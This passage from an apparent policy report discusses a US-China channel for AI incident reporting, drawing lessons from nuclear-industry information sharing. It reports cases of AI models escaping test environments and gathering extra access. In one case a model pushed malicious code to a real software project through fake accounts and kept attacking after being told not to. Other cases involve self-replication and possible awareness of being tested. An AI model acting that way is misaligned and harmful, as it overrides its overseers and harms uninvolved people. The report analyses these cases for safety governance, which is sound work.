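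The Moscow center is still active. In April 2026 it held a meeting on repair documents at a Russian plant, with participants from Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus, according to Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair* (2026). In August the Belarusian nuclear power plant reported that its specialists had joined one of the center's reviews. No European Union country was listed at the April meeting, which may be a sign that members are drifting into blocs that share less with each other, though one meeting is weak evidence.

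WANO was least able to help Zaporizhzhia, the nuclear plant in most danger. Russian forces have held the plant, Europe's largest, since March 2022. That October, WANO's board resolved that no plant should become isolated from the industry. Its chief executive said he would normally have sent a review team at once but could not until the team's safety was assured (World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*). By July 2023, Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear operator, had received some help remotely.

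### What governments tell each other

Governments notify each other of nuclear accidents under a 1986 convention. They exchange reports of less serious events through a system the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA).

The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident only on the evening of April 28, 1986, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. In response to this silence, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on September 26, and it now has 136 parties (NEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*). The convention requires a government to notify the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith" (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then details such as the weather and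 measurements of the release. It must explain the likely cause only as far as this bears on the release across the border. Each government must also keep a contact point available at all hours.

The duty to report an accident applies only if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety on the other side. Three Mile Island would probably not have qualified, because it released little radioactive material and Canada is hundreds of kilometers away. Italy objected to these limits when it signed, saying that governments should have to report every accident.

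India objected that the convention let governments give notice of nuclear weapons accidents but didn't require it. India signed anyway because the five nuclear-weapon states had given a "solemn assurance" that they would notify all accidents, according to the declarations recorded in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Britain's and China's written promises were narrower, covering only accidents whose effects might cross a border. The United States, China and the Soviet Union also opted out of the convention's procedures for arbitration and the International Court of Justice, so another government can't take them to court for failing to give notice.

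In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at Mayak. Russia denied that there had been an accident and notified nobody. The levels in Europe were too low to harm health, so Russia could also have argued that the duty to notify did not apply. Monitoring can reveal an unreported release, but it does not force the government responsible to explain what happened.

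Countries share near-misses through the other channel, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. The NEA set it up in 1978, and in 1983 the IAEA opened it to all its members with nuclear power. NEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* (2020) lists 35 participating countries, including the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran. The system encourages them to report near-misses and minor events that could lead to worse ones.

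Countries sent 246 reports to the international reporting system from 2015 to 2017. That is 82 a year, or roughly one for every five reactors. The system is meant for well-analyzed events with lessons for other countries, so a low number isn't necessarily a bad sign, but governments surely hold back some events that would qualify. A review of the reports found failures similar to those of earlier years, which suggests that plants had not always acted on the lessons. Countries also discuss events in person. At a meeting in autumn 2025, representatives gave more than 20 presentations on recent events, according to NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025).

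The table shows how the arrangements divide up the work.

| Event | 1986 convention | Government reporting system | WANO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valve sticks open at a power plant, but nothing escapes | No duty | Government may report it | Operator should report it |
| A power plant releases radiation that may reach a neighbor | Government must notify at once | Government should report the lessons later | Operator should report it |
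| A damaged warhead releases radiation that may reach a neighbor | Government may notify | Outside the system | Outside the system |

A convention on AI could use the same trigger. If a model had reached a foreign network, or was likely to, its government would have to tell that country. The forty-minute escape would require notification if the outside network was abroad. Otherwise, the government could share what it learned later through a slower channel, as it would for a stuck valve.

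### Before and after Fukushima

Neither system prevented the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on March 11, 2011, although operators had already seen a similar flood at the Blayais plant in France. In December 1999 a storm drove water over that plant's defenses and flooded rooms that held safety pumps. EDF, which ran Blayais, strengthened its plants against floods. In 2008 engineers working for Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, estimated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 meters. The company chose to study the matter further. The 2011 tsunami was about that high. It flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

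Reviewers from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) paid much more attention to how crews ran a plant than to whether its design could withstand a disaster. A plant whose sea wall was far too low could therefore do well in a review. WANO also could not require a plant to accept a visit. In a description hosted by the IAEA, reviewing every reactor at least once every six years is a "long-term goal".

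In 2002 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years, in some cases to hide cracks. An engineer had told the Japanese regulator in 2000, and the regulator gave his name to the company. Because WANO's reports are secret, outsiders can't tell whether its reviewers suspected anything.

After the accident, 14 senior executives from 12 countries drew up reforms. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), reviews now take place every four years, members must host them, and other organizations' reviews can count if they meet the same standard. WANO also began to examine emergency plans and some aspects of design. These changes fixed the most obvious gaps, but WANO still can't fine an operator or close a plant. In July 2023, Chigusa said that performance was improving slowly overall but that significant events and losses of outside power had increased. Better reporting could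 explain some of the increase.

Peer review between governments isn't much stricter. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, countries submit reports on their own plants and question each other about them. Thirteen countries did not file for the 2026 meeting and 11, including China, filed late, according to the meeting's *Summary Report* (2026). Most of the 13 have no nuclear power plants, so China's late filing is more notable.

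### Whether AI developers share a fate

WANO works under conditions that AI developers only partly share. The clearest difference is that a utility in Georgia loses no customers to one in Guangdong, while American and Chinese AI developers compete for users in much of the world. Suppose a warning costs the sender $1 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident at another company by 0.1 percentage points. If that accident would cost the sender $2 billion in new restrictions and lost public support, the warning is worth $2 million to the sender, which gains by giving it. But if the accident would also bring the sender $1.5 billion from the other company's customers, its net loss would be only $500 million. The warning would then be worth $500,000, which is less than it costs, so a selfish company would not give it.

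Competition need not rule out sharing safety information. Many American power companies began competing in the 1990s, and INPO survived. The oil industry is a less encouraging example. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute modeled on INPO. It warned that oil companies would be more protective of their technology than utilities, and that the industry's main lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, was not suited to run it. The companies nevertheless set up a Center for Offshore Safety within that lobby group the next year.

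One nuclear accident hurts the whole industry. After Fukushima, Germany shut eight reactors within days and later closed the rest, and China stopped approving new plants for more than a year. AI has had no comparable case so far. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face brought subpoenas for OpenAI and new safety plans in California, but it's hard to see how it hurt a developer in Beijing. An American accident might help Chinese companies if Washington responded by slowing American ones. Shared harm is a much stronger reason to share information about failures that cross borders, but it is a poor basis for expecting companies to share everything else.

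The separation from weapons carries over least well to AI. WANO deals only with civilian plants, and a report on a stuck relief valve contains nothing about warheads, but a report on how a frontier model escaped may describe an ability that an army could use. Reactors are also a mature technology whose general design every WANO member knows, unlike new AI models.

A test environment resembles a reactor more closely than a model does. Its relay servers, alarms and staffing have little to do with weapons, and reviewers could inspect them while the environment runs an old, public model. Engineers at cloud providers and testing firms know these systems and would make less awkward inspectors than rivals' employees. An American team and a Chinese team could each inspect laboratories in their own country and exchange only their recommendations. As with WANO's recommendations, someone would then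 have to return to check that the laboratories had followed them.

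## Published safety research and system cards as a warning channel

Some warnings about AI already pass between the United States and China without any agreement or intermediary, because developers and institutes publish them. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that OpenAI and Google had tested their leading models for the ability to copy themselves and had reported the lowest level of risk. The Fudan team applied the same method to two weaker models that anyone could download. Meta's model made a working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90%. The tests put few obstacles in the models' way, so they don't show that either model could escape from a guarded laboratory. But American publications had led to a Chinese test whose results were available to both countries.

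Many such warnings appear in system cards, the documents developers publish with new models to describe their capabilities, tests and risks. OpenAI's September 2024 card for its o1 model described a hacking test in which the target computer had failed to start. The model used a mistake in the test system's setup to get the answer another way. OpenAI called the behavior benign but noted that the model had gathered extra access when its goal proved impossible. Any laboratory could have checked its own test systems after reading this. OpenAI's models nevertheless broke out of a test environment 22 months later, so even the company that publishes a warning may not learn enough from it.

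### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was comparing two simulated networks it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models on them 122 times, asking each to find a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see the most the models could do. Unlike the model in the invented example, none of these had to break out. In ten runs, models used the access they had been given to act against real people and organizations.

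Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one of 35 (3%). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

The institute noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. It published its account on August 4, after telling GitHub, the website where much of this had happened. The institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. Mistakes in some instructions had also made the task look impossible by the intended route, although in some runs the model misbehaved even with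 correct instructions. A laboratory in Shanghai could act on all of this without knowing how the attack worked, by restricting internet access, monitoring tests live and checking that each task has a solution.

The institute and Anthropic did not publish their separate analyses of the model's behavior until October 23, 12 weeks after the discovery. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the event in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its own progress to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they included all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 replays. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said that the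 attack would harm a real person.

In 100 other simulated scenarios, six of the eight models tested sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Newer Anthropic models behaved better, but the company and the institute disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A foreign laboratory would want to know which, because only better training would be worth copying.

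The institute published enough for others to repeat much of the work. Järviniemi and colleagues give the edited summary and list 15 bad reasons that models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real developers also have. A Chinese laboratory could run a similar replay on its own model and search its logs for the same reasons. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so the laboratory could not easily rerun the test on that model. It also could not check the original transcripts. Only a few researchers at the institute and Anthropic saw them in full before the institute began sharing them with METR, the outside evaluator.

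There is some evidence that Chinese institutions use this kind of material. The World Internet Conference's November study, which had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, drew on published safety tests and public records of AI incidents. It also called for making case studies available to more countries. But the study doesn't show that any Chinese laboratory changed how it tests models, and a laboratory that did so would not need to announce it.

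American officials may have had a better source than the published report. A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) lists the American government's testing center among the bodies that the institute promptly brought in. If the comment is right, the United States, as an ally, could ask questions during the investigation, while China had to rely on the report.

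### The limited release of Mythos Preview

The earlier Mythos case was more a warning about what models could do than about a failure. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organizations, most of them American. It was the first model that could automatically find large numbers of serious software flaws, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Its system card also described a near-miss. A researcher had asked an early version to try to escape a closed test environment and send him a message. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

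The US government reacted that week, when the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. The temporary withdrawal of the successor, Mythos 5, followed in June, and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse followed in July.

Chinese companies could not use Mythos Preview, but they could read its system card. If the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind in hacking, as the UK institute's later tests suggested, Chinese developers could expect to have a similar model between August and November. They therefore had several months to strengthen their test environments, which is more time than almost any confidential report would give a rival. The release of Mythos Preview also helped prompt talks between the two governments.

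However, Chinese companies received the warning without the tool, so they could only prepare for someone else to find flaws in their products, while American firms with early access could find and fix their own. An official in Beijing could reasonably have read the announcement both as a safety warning and as news that American companies had a powerful new means of attack. Publication doesn't settle which reading is right, because the reader can't question the company in private.

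The announcement also disclosed details of the model's capabilities that a careful official would have removed from a near-miss report. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise a model's capabilities at launch, but much less reason to describe a safeguard that failed. As a result, an analyst can learn a lot about a model from its system card while an engineer learns little about the environment in which it was tested.

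Publication on a company's website is a poor way to first notify the victim of an AI incident. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service. Australia is a US ally, so its officials had little reason to suspect an American attack. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have needed to know at once whether anyone had ordered the intrusion and whether the model was still inside.

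### Who publishes what

American companies publish far more about AI threats than Chinese ones. AI Imperative 2030's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the American firms, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new risks involving their products, services or customers. The comparison needs some care because the result suits the project's aims. AI Imperative 2030 is part of the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, and campaigns for the United States to win the AI race.

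A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, shows a similar pattern. It lists public reports from three of five American developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) on the misuse of AI models. Meta had published only on its social media platforms, and xAI had not said whether it would publish such reports. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the institute lists mainly Chinese rules that require reports to the authorities.

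One of the Chinese companies, Z.ai, did tell the institute that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, had held a live emergency drill in the past year, and had contacts at government agencies it could reach at any hour. So the Chinese government may know a good deal that the public doesn't.

Both comparisons cover misuse by customers more than failures inside a laboratory. The American lead in late 2025 was largely in reporting such misuse. A company that announces it has banned a group of propagandists looks vigilant, so it loses little by publishing. The Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American developers.

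That changed in the summer of 2026. By October, Järviniemi and colleagues could cite disclosures about unauthorized actions by models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. They cite none from a Chinese company, but they weren't conducting a survey, and news reports had already linked Moonshot to a similar incident.

Chinese laboratories do publish some safety findings. Researchers affiliated with Alibaba reported in a technical paper that their model had tried to mine cryptocurrency. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models for hacking, deception and self-replication. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* that September, about eight months after releasing it. Apart from the Alibaba paper, these publications cover what models do in planned tests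 and include very little about what has gone wrong in a company's own work.

Chinese developers make up for some of this by releasing the models themselves. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, so American researchers can test them without waiting for a report. In September 2025 the American government's testing center found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Chinese researchers can't examine the leading American models as freely. Testing released models can't replace near-miss reports, though, because it won't show whether an earlier version escaped during training.

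### What Anthropic told METR and not the public

A published report is most believable when it damages its publisher. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic released a 186-page risk report that raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off in contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as the most serious disclosure in the document, although most coverage led with the risk rating. It is hard to see what Anthropic could gain by inventing such a lapse, so a government has more reason to believe this admission than a company's claim that its safeguards work well.

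A company that discloses embarrassing facts can still leave out something worse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi thought better of Anthropic for revealing alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose, provided that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". METR's reviews give outsiders a partial check on such omissions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR's best guess in the review was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public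 version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is a serious omission for a foreign reader. Monitoring stopped the invented escape after forty minutes, and a Chinese laboratory that copied Anthropic's methods from the public report might trust them too much. Officials who remove details for security reasons could cause the same problem if they delete the examples in which an alarm failed but keep the description of the alarm. The shorter report would make the alarm seem more reliable than it is.

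Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) much more heavily in November, removing most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July had been low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said the models had not crossed it, though with less confidence than before. A foreign government can therefore read METR's conclusion but not most of the evidence for it.

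Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Its subject was different, so this isn't good evidence that companies are becoming more secretive. But it suggests that publication will work less well as a warning the more that evidence of danger overlaps with commercial secrets.

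METR states whether the company redacted anything and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. A similar statement would be worth including in a government notice. Washington could tell Beijing, for example, that it had left out details of a model's behavior that would make the event look more serious. That would reveal something about the model, but Chinese engineers would be less likely to mistake a partial report for a complete one.

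### Delay, misuse and the freedom to stop

Published warnings vary greatly in how late they come.

| Event | When it happened | First detailed public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent sends queries to a public chatbot without permission | September 20, 2026 | September 25, 2026 | Five days |
| Models act against outsiders in the UK institute's test | July 25–28, 2026 | August 4, 2026 | A week after the last action |
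| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to an outside system | January 2026 | September 9, 2026 | More than seven months |
| Anthropic's biological-weapons filters are off for contractors | May 2025 to April 2026 | August 14, 2026 | More than three months after it ended |

The seven-month delay occurred mostly because Anthropic had not noticed the January case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the three cases it announced in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the January case because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which it found in August only while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A duty to publish within a week would not have produced an earlier warning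 about the January case, but an earlier outside review might have.

Publishing is easier than negotiating an agreement, and a finding published online also reaches small developers, universities and countries that neither Washington nor Beijing would invite into an exchange. But it reaches criminals too. The UK institute handled this risk sensibly. It explained what its models had tried to do and which controls it had lacked, redacted sensitive details and contacted the people affected. That worked because it had already stopped the tests. A developer that can't yet prevent a model's behavior has a stronger reason to tell other laboratories privately first.

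Publication is also easy to stop. Some laws now require developers to publish safety documents but leave them a lot of choice about what to include. Officials have reportedly told the American testing center to stop publishing its reports. A company facing subpoenas or preparing to sell shares might decide to disclose less in its next system card, and no agreement would give Beijing grounds to object. Beijing might not even notice, since a developer that has stopped reporting near-misses can publish the same system card as one that has had none.

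## The US-China incident channel and the near-misses it could carry

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. A government that hid a serious incident might soon be breaking a promise to the other, although a developer that stops publishing breaks no promise to Beijing. Neither government has said whether the channel would cover an event like the forty-minute escape.

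### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next US administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies involved, attributes this mainly to the talks being run by generalist diplomats and White House staff rather than by institutions with the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results.

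The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but Washington did not issue a matching statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something narrower, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Fudan University's assessment of the summit (2026) called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising, while the introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

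Relations over AI then worsened on September 8, when three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation groundless. Bessent still met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on September 20, and said afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

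The White House announced the agreement late on September 25, the last day of Xi's state visit to Washington, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government announced it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. Each creates a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls these "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls them "AI incidents". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The difference probably won't matter unless the two governments disagree over whether the channel covers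 fairly simple software, such as the kind that steers a drone.

The Chinese government also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The government's one-page statement gave few details.

### The Shenzhen meeting

On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

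Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They still disagreed about regulation, which Trump warned could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

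The next day Bessent told CNBC about a more specific understanding. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These two red lines differ, because a ship's guns that fire automatically at an incoming missile would cross the first but perhaps not the second.

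The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions or the incident channel. The public evidence for the military understanding is therefore mostly one American official's description. As of November 28, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

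### What the governments have not announced

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what a government should do after receiving an alert. It also reported that they had not announced a date for the November round of the dialogue.

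The few public clues about whether the channel will cover near-misses conflict. Bessent's New York proposal covered incidents that *could* threaten national security, which can include events that cause no harm. The New York talks also dealt with early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. But by November Bessent was talking about "serious incidents". The best available hint of Chinese thinking is the World Internet Conference's definition, which covers only events that did harm. The channel will probably cover near-misses that reach the other country but not those that stay inside a laboratory.

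The two governments may also struggle to agree on a threshold based on what a model can do. An American executive order of June 2026 created a test of hacking ability to decide which models need special review. Asia Society explains that the test is classified because publishing the threshold could reveal something about American cyber operations. Washington can hardly negotiate with Beijing over a threshold it keeps secret from the American public. A threshold based on what happened, such as "a model entered a network in the other country", would avoid this problem, and the other country could sometimes check whether it had been met.

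### Unanswered calls

The United States and China already have two hotlines, one between their leaders and one between their defense departments, but neither has worked well in a crisis.

In May 1999, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Washington said the bombing was an accident, but nobody in Beijing answered its calls on the leaders' hotline. Jiang Zemin, then China's president, did not speak to President Clinton for a week. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island, and Chinese officials again did not answer American calls. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days.

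The defense line, which opened in 2008, has the added drawback of requiring 48 hours' notice of a call. China did not use it in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, or in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The 1999 case is the most worrying for AI, because the American message was very similar to the one Washington would send about an escaped model. It said that something American had hit something Chinese by accident. Many Chinese people did not believe it was an accident, and China's leaders may not have wanted to take a call before deciding how to respond. A written message would help a little, because an official can receive one without agreeing to talk. The system could also confirm delivery automatically, but neither measure would make Beijing believe the message.

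Regular meetings have a somewhat better record. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The agreement did not prevent the 2001 collision, and China canceled its meetings after Pelosi's visit. But the meetings resumed in April 2024, so the agreement has outlasted several crises. The American and Soviet navies did better, meeting even in the worst years of the 1980s. But their agreement contained rules of conduct, which the 1998 agreement lacks.

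### Two proposals from one institute

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed two overlapping designs. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the maritime consultations as their model. Their dialogue would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents
- exchanging information routinely on risks, incidents and domestic rules
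- setting up procedures for notification
- consulting after an incident to review what happened

A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups that included technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives. Existing defense channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh focus on notification. They wrote after the May summit, when no channel existed, and called their recommendations provisional. They propose a voluntary, bilateral channel run by civilian agencies. It would cover shared risks, including malfunction, loss of control, and misuse or theft by outsiders. It would exclude intelligence exchange, arguments over blame, wider disputes over AI policy, and attacks that clearly came from the other government.

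They suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, since it already runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction system. The government's AI testing center would supply the technical knowledge. China's foreign ministry could lead with help from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead instead.

The proposal also has three tiers, which would govern when and how each side used the channel. Elmgren and Koh do not define them, but they draw on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between reporting, information sharing and response. The tiers could be an immediate alert for an event still in progress, a notice within days for a danger that could recur, and a routine exchange of lessons.

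The routine exchange matters most for near-misses. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". An event can endanger life or property without doing harm, but most near-misses don't require such a response because they are already over. The forty-minute escape needed none once the company had cut the connection. However, the proposal also calls for regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel in working order, and near-misses would be a good subject for them. Discussing minor failures together would prepare staff for an emergency better than only testing the line.

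The exclusion of blame is harder to apply. It makes sense for stolen data or ordinary hacking, where an exchange of accusations would soon wreck the channel. But when a model turns up in a foreign network, the recipient most needs to know whether anyone sent it. The notifying state would have to say in its notice that nobody did, even if the two sides could not then use the channel to dispute that.

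### Who would read the message

Asia Society describes a practical problem it calls the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people who understand frontier models best have little power, and the powerful agencies can't evaluate the models themselves. The American testing center has agreements with the leading developers but can't block a release or speak for the government. The National Security Agency has technical skill and great influence, but few Chinese officials would want to discuss a failure with an American intelligence agency. China divides the work among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the military, and no body has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models.

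In an emergency, somebody has to judge whether the message makes technical sense, and somebody else has to tell commanders or network operators not to retaliate. If the two work in agencies that rarely talk, the instruction not to retaliate could come too late even if the message is clear.

Bessent has led the American side because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. The Treasury has little experience with AI and, in Asia Society's view, too few staff to coordinate everyone who will want a role. But Bessent has the president's confidence, which the testing center lacks. The link to trade could be a weakness. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the New York exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. The current trade truce expires in January 2027. If it collapses, either government might suspend the channel to show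 its displeasure, as China did with military talks in 2022.

Elmgren and Koh recognize that China might demand concessions in return for taking part. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally threatened, and they see signs that this is happening. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview changed attitudes in Washington, and China's national emergency plan now lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the sense of threat lasting through the next dispute over chips or Taiwan.

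### Supporters and sceptics

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the channel requires the two governments only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, when miscalculation is most dangerous. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, thought the New York meeting was a success because both sides promised to keep talking, but said the substance would come only after they had built trust.

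They could both be right. The recipient can check a warning about a criminal's trick without trusting the sender, but can't do the same for a statement that nobody ordered an intrusion.

Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks the channel is easily achievable but doubts that the two governments will use it effectively. He also points out that it excludes companies, which will keep competing. That is a serious gap, since companies will usually know about a near-miss first and American law rarely requires them to report one. Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that waiting for it to mature could take too long. They are probably right about alerts, because an intrusion abroad may be discovered without a company's report. But without company reports, the two governments would soon run out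 of near-misses to share in a routine exchange.

Some arguments for talks could put China off. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This may help persuade Congress, but a Chinese security official would fear giving Washington that insight.

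A middle view is that rivals can cooperate safely on some technical subjects but not others. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those. It is hard to tell which subjects are safe. Asia Society says the two governments could begin with risks they both already recognize, including cybersecurity, but it also calls cybersecurity particularly sensitive because of Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. Biological and nuclear risks look easier to cooperate on, since neither government wants other countries or terrorists to gain such weapons.

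But whether a near-miss is safe to report depends on more than its subject. A warning about hacking may reveal almost nothing, while one about biology may reveal a great deal.

### Five near-misses and the shortest useful messages

The table gives an invented near-miss for each of five classes, with the least revealing message that would still be useful. The United States is the sender in each case, but China would face much the same choice.

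| Near-miss | Least revealing useful message | When to send it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals copy part of a model's weights before an alarm stops them | "Criminals are entering AI laboratories through stolen contractor accounts. Check yours." | Once the company has closed the hole |
| A user gets some help with a dangerous pathogen before the company cuts him off | "People are disguising requests about dangerous pathogens as vaccine research. Check your logs and filters." | Within days, after the company has fixed its filter |
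| A model under test enters a Chinese network and does no harm | "An AI system from a test in our country entered this network of yours at 03:10. Nobody ordered this. We cut its connection at 03:50." | At once |
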